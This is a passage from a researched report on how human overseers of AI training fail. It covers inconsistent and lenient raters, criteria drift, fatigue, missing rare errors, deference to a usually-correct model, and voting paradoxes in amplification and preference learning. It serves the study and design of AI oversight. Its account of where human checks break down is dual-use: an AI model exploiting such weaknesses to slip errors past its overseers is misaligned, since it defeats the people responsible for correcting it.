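The researchers chose the 44 cases for analysis because the scores conflicted, so the cases cannot show how often people contradict themselves on identical items. The researchers acknowledge that they also had to guess at mental states from scores and content to sort the cases. Repeating items would not reveal every problem either. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both can be consistent while measuring different things.

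### Less consistent raters were more lenient

Ghafouri and colleagues found signs that averaging more ratings would not cancel the errors in PluriHarms, as it would if the inconsistency were random. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65.

If two groups of equal size differ by 13 points, the average of all raters is about 6.5 points below that of the more consistent group. Hiring more raters from the same population makes the average more precise without moving it, so a prompt that one group rates slightly above the threshold for "harmful" can stay below it in the overall average no matter how many people rate it.

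To see how much this could matter, the researchers repeatedly drew panels of five raters and took a majority verdict on each prompt, with a score of 50 as the dividing line. They report that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Their appendix lists 17 flips out of 150 prompts (11.3%) when only the more consistent raters vote, and 11 when only the less consistent ones do. Together the two counts make 18.7%, so the published figure seems to combine them. Even at 11.3%, the choice of raters changed the verdict on about one prompt in nine.

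This analysis used a different measure of inconsistency from the 15-point rule. For each rater and each theme, such as privacy, the researchers calculated the ratio of the spread of scores within the theme to the spread in random sets of that rater's scores. A high ratio may indicate carelessness, but it can also mean that the rater carefully separated mild prompts from serious ones on the same theme. Someone who gives a high score to everything on a theme has a low ratio and a high average. Part of the link between consistency and strictness may therefore come from the measure itself, and the more consistent raters were not necessarily the better ones. As Ghafouri and colleagues say, it is an open question whether filtering improves the models trained on such data.

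Their paper also considers the reply that better statistics could handle inconsistent ratings. The standard Bradley–Terry model gives every answer a hidden quality score, and the chance that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two scores. Researchers can extend the model so that each rater has their own reliability and each item its own difficulty. On this view, the inconsistency is noise, and the field already has the tools to model it in more detail.

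Ghafouri and colleagues argue that projects should treat the kinds of inconsistency differently, discarding non-attitudes but asking again more carefully about constructed preferences. A single noise distribution hides that difference. They also consider standard noise models poorly suited to errors that lean in one direction. They accept that such models exist, and that some inconsistency is informative. A rater who prefers A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and a model can reasonably learn that. The random oracle in the debate research described earlier treats human judgment in much the same way.

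A model that estimates a separate leaning for each rater could represent a group of people who are both erratic and lenient. But the ratings alone would not show whether that group is too lenient or the other group is too strict. Settling that requires an outside standard, such as questions with known answers, and questions of value may not have one.

### Criteria drift

People also change their standards because of what they see while judging. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) calls this criteria drift. The researchers watched nine industry practitioners use a tool that builds automatic checks for a language model's output. In the default task, a model extracted well-known people, organisations and other named things from tweets, and the practitioners marked each output good or bad.

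Participants needed criteria to grade outputs but discovered many of those criteria only by grading. Some wanted to add a criterion when they saw a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted an existing one. Two participants at first rejected any output in which even one extracted item was not a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. Several participants went back and changed earlier grades, while one twice marked an output as bad just to stay consistent with previous grades.

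The study was small and its sessions were short, so participants might have settled on fixed criteria with more time. Shankar and colleagues doubt this, because participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs they saw, and a different model would produce new outputs. In amplification, X changes throughout training, so the overseer would keep seeing new kinds of subanswers.

That is a problem for the human predictor H′, whose training records would mix old standards with new ones. Suppose an overseer makes 1,000 decisions under the rule that all items in an output must be proper nouns, and another 1,000 under the rule that most must be. The overseer would reject an output with two proper nouns out of three under the first rule and accept it under the second. If H′ isn't given the date of each decision, it will learn to accept such outputs about half the time, a policy that the overseer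 never held. Shankar and colleagues did not train a predictor on their participants' grades, so this is an inference from how such models learn.

Fresh decisions during training would help H′ only if they outweighed the old ones. Discarding the old decisions would solve the problem but would mean paying for new ones. Drift may also be an improvement, since people often understand a task better after some practice. In that case, H′ would keep applying a standard that the overseer had good reason to abandon.

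### Which contradictions act as random error

The three equivalent pairs in PluriHarms show how to tell random inconsistency from a systematic effect of wording. The average score stays the same when raters change their scores in both directions, but it moves when the wording shifts many scores the same way.

| Subject of the two prompts | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 points | Average harm score for each wording |
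|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 5% | 6.2 and 6.2 |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 22% | 48.2 and 49.3 |
| Overriding a reactor's safety controls | 24% | 79.6 and 64.7 |

Individual raters were almost equally inconsistent on the security and reactor prompts. On the security prompts, their changes nearly cancelled out, so a large enough panel would have given both versions about the same score. On the reactor prompts, the average fell by 15 points, and a larger panel would only have confirmed the gap. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and some raters may have seen a real difference between the two reactor requests. If they did not, the wording caused a shared error.

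Random wavering by one person therefore counts as random error, and so does disagreement between people who waver independently. A vote can reduce both, although the figures above suggest that panels would need many more than three people. H′ can also reduce both. If an overseer accepts a certain kind of subanswer 80% of the time, a predictor that always gives the more likely decision will accept it every time, in effect taking a vote over many past decisions.

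Wu's experiments with reward models, which learn to predict human preferences, give some support for this. When he swapped 10% of the training labels at random, their accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. But random swaps also narrowed the gap between the scores for better and worse answers, which halved once 16% of labels were wrong in a smaller model and 33% in a larger one. Errors concentrated on close comparisons did more harm. With 30% of labels swapped, the smaller model reversed its preference on 40% of comparisons if the swaps fell on the closest pairs, and on 23% if they fell on the clearest. The three-day retest showed that people are least consistent on close comparisons too. However, an unsure person chooses more or less at random, whereas Wu reversed every label in the targeted group.

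Sensitivity to wording, a tendency toward leniency and drifting criteria affect many judgments in the same way, unlike random error. H′ would learn them too, and polling several copies of it would not correct them, because every copy would have the same habits.

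## Do overseers err more when they are tired or when errors are rare?

A person who prefers one answer on Monday and the other on Thursday may have been tired on one of those days. The retest figures above don't distinguish tiredness from other causes of inconsistency, but the cause matters in a tree of judgments. If tired people err more, mistakes will bunch toward the end of a shift, and overseers who keep the same hours will make them at the same time. Overseers may also become less careful once X is good, because nearly every subanswer they read is then correct and they hardly ever find a mistake.

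### Decision fatigue and the parole judges

Time-on-task decline is a fall in speed or accuracy during continuous work on the same task. Decision fatigue is narrower. *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners' Prescribing Decisions* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a gradual shift toward decisions that take less mental effort. A tired overseer might accept subanswers without checking them, or ask two subquestions where five would be better.

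The best-known evidence comes from Israeli parole hearings. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed more than 1,000 rulings. Eight experienced judges made them over 50 days (Columbia Business School, *How extraneous factors impact judicial decisionmaking*, 2011). Two food breaks divided each day into three sessions. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, then jumped back to about 65% after the break. The researchers cautiously suggested that judges worn down by repeated decisions fall back on the status quo, which is to refuse.

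A decline in parole approvals over a session is evidence of fatigue only if similar cases come up early and late. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, doubted that they do. They examined 227 decisions from 12 hearing days and interviewed people involved in the process, including three attorneys and a judge. They concluded that the order was not random and that prisoners without a lawyer, who were less likely to win parole, usually went last. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they controlled for legal representation.

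Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, showed that a judge who never tires could produce much the same fall in favourable rulings before a break and rise after it. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2. A judge with little time before lunch may avoid starting cases that look long, which are more often favourable. Glöckner simulated an error-free judge who postpones any case that would overrun the session. With five minutes left, 12% of the favourable cases would still fit, against 46% of the unfavourable ones. Since 36% of all cases were favourable, only about 13% of the cases that fit would be favourable. The postponed cases then open the next session, which raises the rate of favourable rulings after the break.

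The simulation assumes that judges can roughly guess how long the next case will take. Without that assumption, the fall shrank to roughly 15%, and it appeared only when Glöckner dropped the last 5% of cases in each session, as the original analysis had done.

He also found the original effect implausibly large. Psychologists often express an effect as d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. The fall in favourable rulings corresponds to a d of 1.96. When 23 laboratories tested mental depletion on 2,142 people, they found a d of 0.04.

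*Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025) found a "similar, though weaker, pattern" in newly collected decisions from the same courts, dating from 2005 to 2008. The presence of a lawyer did not explain the pattern, and there was little sign that judges' planning was the main cause. Two of the four researchers had worked on the original study, so this is not an independent replication. Case order probably has some effect in these courts, but the fall from 65% to nearly zero is not a reliable measure of how tiredness affects judgment.

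### A test on 174 nurses

*No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) uses a setting that largely avoids the problem of case order. Nurses on 1177, a Swedish medical helpline, use a five-step scale to rate how urgently each caller needs care. Calls reach them in a nearly random order, so nurses cannot save the quick ones for the end of a shift. The dataset covered 231,076 calls and 174 nurses, and a journal accepted the analysis plan before the researchers had access to the data.

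For a few hours each afternoon, nurses finishing a morning shift work alongside colleagues who have just arrived. Andersson and colleagues compared the two groups. In their sample, the morning nurses had worked 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls, while the new arrivals had worked 0.6 hours and taken about four. They also compared runs of at least five calls just before a break with runs just after it. If tired nurses save effort, they should more often give their usual rating for that type of call. They should also choose higher ratings, since sending a doubtful case to a doctor is safe and requires less questioning.

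The differences were small. Nurses at the end of a shift gave ratings 0.07 points higher on a scale from 0 to 4, equivalent to rating one call in 14 a step higher. The plausible range was from no change to about one call in seven. Their odds of giving their usual rating were 7% higher, with a plausible range from 6% lower to 20% higher. Before breaks, both differences were slightly in the opposite direction. Andersson and colleagues calculated that, in each of the four tests, the data were at least 22 times more likely if fatigue had no effect than if it had the predicted effect.

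That ratio, called a Bayes factor, depends on the range of effect sizes assumed in the statistical model beforehand. The range here included effects far larger than the whole rating scale, which makes any small effect look like support for no effect. A rough recalculation from the published estimate suggests that, if the model were limited to effects of a few tenths of a point at most, the urgency result at the end of a shift would be close to neutral. The estimated ranges are therefore more informative. They rule out a large effect of a day's work on these ratings, but not a small one.

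The more important limit for overseers is that nobody recorded which ratings were correct. A tired nurse who rated some calls too high and others too low could leave the average unchanged. The nurses also used decision-support software, which may have made their judgments more consistent.

In the same data, researchers could easily mistake a change in callers for fatigue. Nurses gave the highest rating to 14.8% of calls around 8 a.m., 19.3% around 6 p.m. and 21.1% around midnight, but the mix of callers also changes during the day, for example when local clinics close. Many positive findings in medicine are open to the same objection. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* cites studies in which doctors prescribed more antibiotics as a shift advanced and more opioids for back pain by the end of the day.

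Evidence on accuracy is harder to find. One of the 23 articles covered by *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* analysed 605,835 earnings forecasts by financial analysts, who became less accurate and relied more on rules of thumb when they issued many forecasts in a day. Forecasts can be checked against actual earnings, so their accuracy is more comparable to an overseer's error rate than parole rulings are. But analysts may issue the most forecasts on days of unusual news, when forecasting is harder, so fatigue may not be the only cause of the extra errors.

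In *Intensive care physicians' experiences of decision fatigue*, 19 doctors described mental exhaustion on the ward and how they thought it affected their decisions. The nurse study suggests that people can feel this way without their decisions changing much over an ordinary working day.

### Fatigue and strain in data labelling

Direct evidence from the people who label AI answers is limited. Preference datasets often include the time of each judgment, but they do not reliably identify the rater and usually omit breaks, workload and what the rater had read earlier, so an outsider can rarely tell whether a label came from a rater's first hour of work or their seventh.

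In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that raters under sustained strain come to favour answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation, and that this preference grows with the amount of distressing material they have read. In the title, "rater state" means a person's current mood, attention and ability to regulate emotion, and RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences between answers.

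If distressing prompts cause this during preference work, labels should drift within a session as the recent share of such prompts rises. If the strain comes from another job, such as labelling violent content for safety, the effect should appear some time after those assignments. Raters who share a schedule and a workload might also drift together. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk accept that their hypothesis would lose support if labels stayed stable within sessions, or if the drift disappeared once researchers controlled for changes in topic, model version and instructions.

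Their arithmetic shows how large the resulting bias could be. As with the lenient raters in PluriHarms, hiring more people would not remove it. Let p₀ be the chance that an unaffected rater prefers the comforting answer, f the share of labels that raters give under strain, and δ the change in preference that strain causes. The share of all labels that favour the comforting answer is then

p = p₀ + fδ

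If strain affects a fifth of the labels and raises the preference by 15 percentage points on those labels, an even split becomes 53% to 47%. Shared working conditions can also make a large group of raters only as informative as a much smaller group of independent ones. A later section covers this separate problem.

These numbers are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer no direct evidence that preference raters change in this way. The documented strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and testing its link with accumulated exposure would require companies' private records. They also attribute the change to distress more than tiredness, so it would matter more for an overseer handling questions about self-harm than for one comparing transit systems.

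Ordinary fatigue would be fairly simple to test directly. Researchers could give overseers questions with known answers at random points in a shift and compare error rates by the hour. If the timing were not random, harder questions might cluster at the end of the day, as harder cases may have in the parole hearings.

### Losing attention within half an hour

Attention can lapse long before the end of a workday. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments prompted by radar operators missing signals. His participants watched a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps, one per second, and responded whenever it made a double step, which happened only 12 times each half hour. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each of the next three.

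Psychologists call this fall the vigilance decrement. Many experiments have reproduced it, but reviewers disagree about its cause. In 2008 Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews argued that monitoring is hard mental work that uses up people's capacity for attention. In 2016 David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek argued that researchers had often mistaken a growing reluctance to respond for a loss of ability to detect signals.

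The remedy depends on which explanation is right. An overseer who can no longer tell good subanswers from bad ones needs rest or help. An overseer who can still tell them apart but now demands stronger evidence before objecting might need only reminders that errors exist, or a reward for finding them.

### Why rare errors are easy to miss

Reluctance of this kind also helps to explain the prevalence effect, the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools among other objects in cluttered pictures. They changed how often a tool was present:

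| Pictures containing a tool | Tools missed | Missed tools per 1,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 35 |
| 10% | 16% | 16 |
| 1% | 30% | 3 |

The last column shows that fewer targets slip through in total when targets are rare, because there are fewer to miss. A better X therefore still gives the overseer fewer bad subanswers to pass on, but the overseer becomes less useful as a filter.

Amplification makes errors rare by design, and each successful round of training makes checking less rewarding. Suppose that X answers 99% of subquestions correctly and an overseer combines five subanswers at a time. All five will be right in about 95% of cases, so the overseer meets a faulty set about once in 20 questions. If X improves to 99.9%, that happens about once in 200.

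An earlier calculation showed that errors stay contained in a tree with five subquestions per overseer only if fewer than a fifth of wrong subanswers make the answer above them wrong. The laboratory miss rates fall on both sides of that threshold. In the 781-node tree with a 1% error rate at every node, a miss rate of 7% would make about one final answer in 65 wrong, and a miss rate of 30% would make about one in eight wrong. These estimates show how sensitive the tree is to overseers' attention. They are not a forecast, because they assume that every missed error makes the answer above it wrong and that checking text works like searching pictures.

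In 2007 Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff let participants correct their last response, and most of the extra misses of rare targets disappeared. Many participants had apparently seen the target just after pressing the key for "absent", which they had got into the habit of pressing over a long run of empty pictures. In 2009, however, Michael Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe used harder images that resembled X-rays of luggage and found that people still missed many rare targets when they could correct themselves.

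Professionals show the effect too, though not in every study. In 2013 Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's screening service over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers during screening, but only 12% of them in a later session where half of the cases had cancer. However, David Gur and colleagues found no significant effect in a 2003 laboratory study that varied the share of abnormal chest images between 2% and 28%. Their lowest rate was still several times higher than the rate of cancer in ordinary breast screening, which may explain part of the difference.

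### Judges who know that the model is usually right

Overseers also have reason to accept what they read because they know that X is good. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to neglect evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the more general tendency to favour information that fits an existing belief. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested how people judge a model's answers when they know that the model is "correct most of the time, but not all of the ...".

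In their first experiment, 192 people answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right on exactly three. Participants gave an initial estimate, questioned the model for as long as they liked, then gave a final estimate. Half also saw the model argue for both options before the conversation.

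Talking to the model raised participants' accuracy from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by always copying its answer. They did show some discernment, as the odds they gave the model's answer rose about 4.5-fold when it was right and 2.2-fold when it was wrong. But the average participant became more confident in wrong answers as well as right ones.

The model was wrong once per participant, or 192 times in all, and participants overruled it in 72 of those cases (38%), compared with the half expected from tossing a coin. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model had itself switched to the right answer during the conversation. Recchia and colleagues attribute 40 of the 72 cases, about a fifth of the model's errors, to successful questioning, for instance when a participant drew contradictory claims out of the model.

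Voting would have led overseers to accept more wrong answers. If each overseer accepts a wrong answer 62% of the time, a majority of three will accept it 68% of the time, even if their judgments are independent. On questions like these, people failed the first reliability condition whether or not they shared errors.

Participants who had read arguments for both options were more accurate when the model was wrong, although their overall score of 73% was not reliably better than the other group's 69%. Kenton and colleagues had found a similar pattern with language models as judges. A chance to win a £6 bonus made no detectable difference, but the bonus depended on whether another model could learn from a participant's questioning, so it was only an indirect incentive to answer correctly.

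The second experiment gave people more time and outside sources. Its 106 participants, freelancers screened for commitment, each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they recorded a first estimate, read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, and gave a second estimate. They then searched the web for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

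Participants with the list scored 73% and those without it scored 74%. Experts thought that only about 40% of the suggested points would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. This is somewhat relevant to amplification, because an overseer who doubts one of X's answers will often have to check it by asking X another question.

After their research, participants in both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. This held in a second wave of participants who earned $15 for every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they confirmed any claim in the explanation, even if its conclusion was wrong. For example, a wrong answer on contract law may contain several true statements about contracts.

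Confirmation bias is a reasonable explanation, but the experiment does not isolate it. Questions that mislead a language model may also have misleading evidence online, so even an unbiased researcher could grow more confident in the wrong answer. A fair comparison would need a large, randomly chosen group researching the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers. Recchia and colleagues recruited ten people to use web searches alone, outside the randomised experiment. They averaged 73%, and two of them, at 90% and 88%, beat all 106 participants who had seen the model's answers. Two others scored only 50% and 58%, so the group was too small and varied to establish whether confirmation bias was the cause.

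### How a team can win without checking anything

The results contrast with those of a more encouraging 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a language model outperformed both unaided people and the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on a test of factual knowledge, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a correct answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one. In a replication dataset the gap was wider, at 3.6 against 5.8. On a reading-comprehension test, the number of messages made no difference.

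They suggest that participants on the factual test often answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. This strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone. For example, suppose a person knows the answers to 20% of a set of two-option questions and guesses the rest, while the model is right on 75% of both the questions the person knows and the others. The person alone scores 60% and the model 75%. Together they score 20% + (80% × 75%) = 80%, even though the person has not detected any flaw in the model's reasoning. The gain disappears once the model correctly answers every question the person knows.

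The message counts are only indirect evidence for this account, since people may also talk longer about harder questions. Even so, a team's success in an oversight experiment on questions that humans can partly answer does not show that humans can judge answers beyond their own knowledge.

Recchia and colleagues cite a review by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, in which combinations of people and AI systems did worse on average than the better of the two alone. People tended to improve results where they were stronger than the AI system and worsen them where they were weaker. An overseer in amplification should be better than the AI system at splitting questions and setting priorities, but perhaps not at judging every subanswer.

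In the 2026 version of their paper, Recchia and colleagues say that their null results apply to the simple methods and settings they tested and are little evidence of how promising AI-assisted oversight is in general. The models they used are also old by current standards. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes for people to find, and the rest might be harder to recognise.

### From screening rooms to short questions

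Researchers have studied fatigue and attention in settings that differ from an overseer's, and the differences affect how far each finding applies to overseers.

Courts are the poorest match for overseers' work because a parole ruling has no known correct answer and refusal is an obvious default. The nurses' work is closer. Their calls averaged 7.6 minutes, about as long as participants spent on each question in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, and each call ended in a choice from a short list. A steep decline in overseers' judgments over a normal working day is therefore unlikely if the job has breaks and some structure. The evidence is less reassuring about open-ended work, such as inventing a good set of subquestions, because these studies have no comparable data on it.

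Mackworth's dial task is even less like the overseer's work. His signals lasted only a moment and came at a pace the participants could not control, whereas a written subanswer stays on the screen until the overseer has finished with it. The vigilance decrement is more relevant to someone who monitors an AI agent's actions as they happen.

The prevalence effect is more likely to apply, because it is caused by a long run of uneventful cases, which overseers would certainly have. However, the searchers in Wolfe's experiments knew what a tool looked like, whereas Recchia and colleagues' participants often lacked the knowledge to recognise an error in surgery or contract law. Both groups let errors pass, but extra attention would help only the searchers. The model's error rate in Recchia and colleagues' experiments also stayed at 25%, which is far from rare. The missing experiment would ask people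 to check short written answers for mistakes they can recognise, with 50%, 10% or 1% of the answers wrong.

Stand-ins have some of these weaknesses but not others. Recchia and colleagues cite several studies that found confirmation bias in language models, so an experiment with model judges may capture part of the deference problem. But it would not capture a person's growing habit of approving answers after seeing 200 correct subanswers, unless the researchers wrote that habit into the prompt.

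### Rest, rotation and planted errors

Rest helps with continuous monitoring. When Mackworth's participants alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour off, their performance did not decline. The nurses already had a lunch break and one or two shorter ones, and their ratings just before a break barely differed from those just after it. Short spells of watching therefore make sense for an overseer who monitors a live stream of events, but extra breaks may add little for one who works through questions at their own pace.

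Rotating people between jobs can serve the same purpose, but the choice of jobs matters. If Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk are right that strain carries over, moving people from violent material to preference labelling would introduce its effects into the preference data.

Planted test items make errors less rare, which neither of these measures does. The project inserts subanswers known to be wrong, records whether overseers catch them, and tells the overseers afterwards. Airport security uses the same idea, with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) reduced misses of rare targets in the laboratory by giving searchers short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback.

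If 1% of X's subanswers are wrong, planting one false item for every 10 subanswers raises the share of errors to about 10% and adds about 10% to the overseers' work. In Wolfe's 2005 figures, people missed 30% of targets at the 1% rate and 16% at the 10% rate. Raising the share to 50%, where they missed 7%, would roughly double the overseers' work.

Planted items also let a project measure what share of errors overseers miss. With about 80 of them, it could estimate a miss rate of 30% to within ten percentage points. If 1% of subanswers contained natural errors, finding 80 of those errors would require checking about 8,000 subanswers with a more reliable method, which the project may not have.

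But the planted errors must resemble the real ones. Overseers who learn to spot a swapped date or a missing "not" may score well on the test and still accept a fluent argument with a false premise. It is also hard to write a convincing wrong answer, and be certain that it is wrong, when no one on the project can answer the question.

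## What happens when overseers disagree about values?

Two careful overseers can give opposite answers to a question about values without either making a mistake, so planted errors cannot test judgments of value. The third reliability condition, that sound overseers can agree on an answer, may therefore fail even if every overseer is rested, attentive and consistent.

### Value judgments inside the transit example

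In the transit example, Christiano and colleagues write that combining the subanswers "requires making value judgments". Such judgments also arise far below the top of the tree. One branch concerns how to trade immediate costs against distant ones. It includes factual questions about interest rates, but also requires evaluating "our intrinsic time preferences". An overseer who cares greatly about future residents might choose a discount rate of 1% a year, and one who cares mainly about current taxpayers might choose 5%. A benefit worth $100 million in 40 years is worth about $67 million today at the first rate and $14 million at the second. The choice could reverse the ranking of the designs, yet the overseer at the top may see only a number that looks like a technical detail.

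The scripted experiments of 2018 could not show what happens when overseers disagree about values. σ¹³(x) has only one correct value, so any two correct scripts will return it. Adding random errors to the script would not have simulated a disagreement about values, because an error is a departure from a known answer. An experiment on values needs a task in which two overseers both follow the instructions properly and still reach different answers.

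HCH avoids disagreement between people because every node is a copy of the same person. Apart from that person's own inconsistency, a copy who receives a discount rate chosen by another copy would have chosen much the same one. But a tree staffed by forty different people can apply one person's idea of fairness in one branch and another person's in the next, and produce a final answer that none of the forty would have given.

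### Ninety-nine good answers and one bad one

Christiano's 2016 example shows how disagreement about values stops voting from reducing errors. Suppose a question has 100 possible answers, 99 good and one bad, and each overseer picks one at random, for an error rate of 1%. Three overseers will give three different answers about 97% of the time, and choosing among those at random leaves the error rate at 1%. Even with 1,000 overseers, each answer gets about ten votes, including the bad one, so the count doesn't show which answer is bad.

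Overseers can avoid this if they vote on which answers are acceptable instead of which is best, as in Christiano's voting procedure. Suppose a panel has two sound overseers and one who proposes the bad answer and votes only for it. Each sound overseer approves the other's proposal with probability a, and neither approves the bad one. The bad answer can win only if both sound overseers reject each other's proposals, which leaves a three-way tie that it wins a third of the time. The error rate falls from ε to about ε(1 − a)². If a is 65%, an error rate of 1% falls to about 0.12%.

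People often accept more than one answer to the same question. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the year of Malaysia's independence, which can be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. The study used 20 Malaysian participants and 107 prompts about value-laden situations. For each prompt, three people separately accepted or rejected each of three AI answers. Participants accepted 65% of the answers they rated. On 79% of prompts, at least two answers had majority support, so choosing a single winner would have discarded an answer that most raters accepted.

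The 79% figure is weaker evidence of shared standards than it seems, because about 80% of prompts would have had two or more answers with majority support if participants had accepted answers at random 65% of the time. The study shows that raters are willing to accept several answers, but approval voting also requires them to reject the same bad ones. An overseer who approves almost everything will approve some bad answers.

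### Majorities that contradict each other

Overseers can run into trouble even when every question has a yes-or-no answer and they agree on how to combine the answers. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, analyse a problem that legal scholars first identified in courts with several judges. Suppose three overseers must decide whether to approve a transit design. They agree that the city should approve it only if it is both affordable and fair, but disagree about whether it meets both conditions.

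| | Affordable? | Fair? | Approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Overseer 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Overseer 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the overseers vote at the leaves of the tree, the root receives two yeses and the design passes. If each overseer works through the whole question and they vote only at the root, the design fails by two votes to one. The result depends on where the project places the vote, even though nobody has reasoned badly or miscounted. The project's engineers might choose that placement for convenience.

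Training could make the contradiction permanent, because X learns to answer subquestions as well as the main question. If the project takes a majority vote on each of the three questions, X will learn to answer that the design is affordable and fair, but that the city should reject it.

Adding overseers is the usual remedy for random error, but it can make a panel's majority votes more likely to contradict each other. Suppose that 60% of overseers consider a design affordable, 60% consider it fair, and the two opinions are unrelated. Only 36% will think it is both, so a large panel will almost always vote that the design is affordable and that it is fair, but reject the claim that it is both. With five requirements, this can happen even if 80% of overseers think the design meets each one, because only 33% will think it meets all five if their opinions are again unrelated.

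List and Pettit prove that replacing majority voting with another rule does not remove the problem. They consider every rule for turning individual judgments on connected questions into group judgments, and they set three conditions:

- The rule must work for any combination of individual judgments, provided that each person's own judgments are consistent.
- It must give every person the same weight.
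- It must treat every question alike, so that the group's answer depends only on how people answered that question.

No rule that meets all three conditions can guarantee group judgments that are complete, consistent, and include everything that follows from them. A project therefore has to give up at least one of these properties.

One way to keep majority votes consistent is to choose overseers who can be lined up so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side and everyone who says no is on the other. With an odd number of overseers, the group's judgments are then those of the person in the middle. Discussion might bring a panel closer to this pattern, although List and Pettit note doubts about whether it brings people together.

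Another way to keep a panel's answers consistent is to require a larger majority. The answers to k connected questions are guaranteed to be consistent if each needs more than (k − 1)/k of the votes. In the transit case k is three, so a panel of three would have to be unanimous, and it would reach no verdict on affordability, fairness or approval.

### What training does with a mixed staff

In the 2018 design, the human predictor H′ learns from recorded decisions. Suppose 60% of the staff put speed first, 40% put access for disabled passengers first, and the records do not show who made each decision. If H′ always gives the most likely decision, the second group has no influence. If H′ instead samples decisions in proportion to the records, each node puts speed first 60% of the time. In a tree with five nodes that require this value judgment, all five will agree only about 9% of the time.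 The wording of a question might tell H′ which view to apply, but the training does not require the nodes to match.

Christiano and colleagues expected many important applications to involve instead learning a reward function, a score for answers, from the amplified overseer and training X to maximise it. If the reward function is learned from comparisons between answers, a mathematical result describes how it will combine the overseers' values.

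Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the model's input, such as the rater's identity. They prove that, with hidden context, the standard Bradley–Terry method ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a rater prefers an answer to another one. Borda count is also the name of an old voting rule. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair of answers is equally likely to appear.

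For example, suppose 60% of overseers rank three transit designs A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The table gives the share of overseers who prefer each row's design to each column's.

| | Over A | Over B | Over C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The learned score puts B first, although 60% of overseers prefer A to B. A would have come first if the comparisons had left out design C, which is nobody's favourite. So when X generates the answers that overseers compare, the mix of answers it happens to produce can affect whose values prevail.

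B may well be the better choice, since 40% of overseers rank A last. But the project never decided to use this rule, and a single score for B doesn't show that the staff were divided.

The rule also rewards dishonesty. If slightly more than a third of A's supporters falsely claim to prefer C to B, B's average falls below 60% and A wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that voting theorists have long known of this weakness in the Borda count. Overseers who care strongly about the outcome and understand how the training works would have a reason to misreport their preferences.

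Comparisons also leave out how much an answer matters to people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions assistant whose users say whether they want information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information is a small nuisance to the 80% of users with high incomes, who each lose one unit of benefit, while the other 20% each gain 20 units. Including the information produces an average gain of 3.2 units per user, but 80% of the comparisons favour leaving it out.

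Provably, no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. Weighting people by the strength of their preferences would have its own danger, because it would give the most influence to those with the most extreme preferences. But if hidden context adds the same kind of ordinary noise to every answer, as random wavering can, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average benefit.

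### How much disagreement comes from values?

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several people had compared the same AI answers. Raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. These figures exclude pairs on which raters expressed only slight preferences or ties.

The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs and looked for likely causes. A pair could have more than one.

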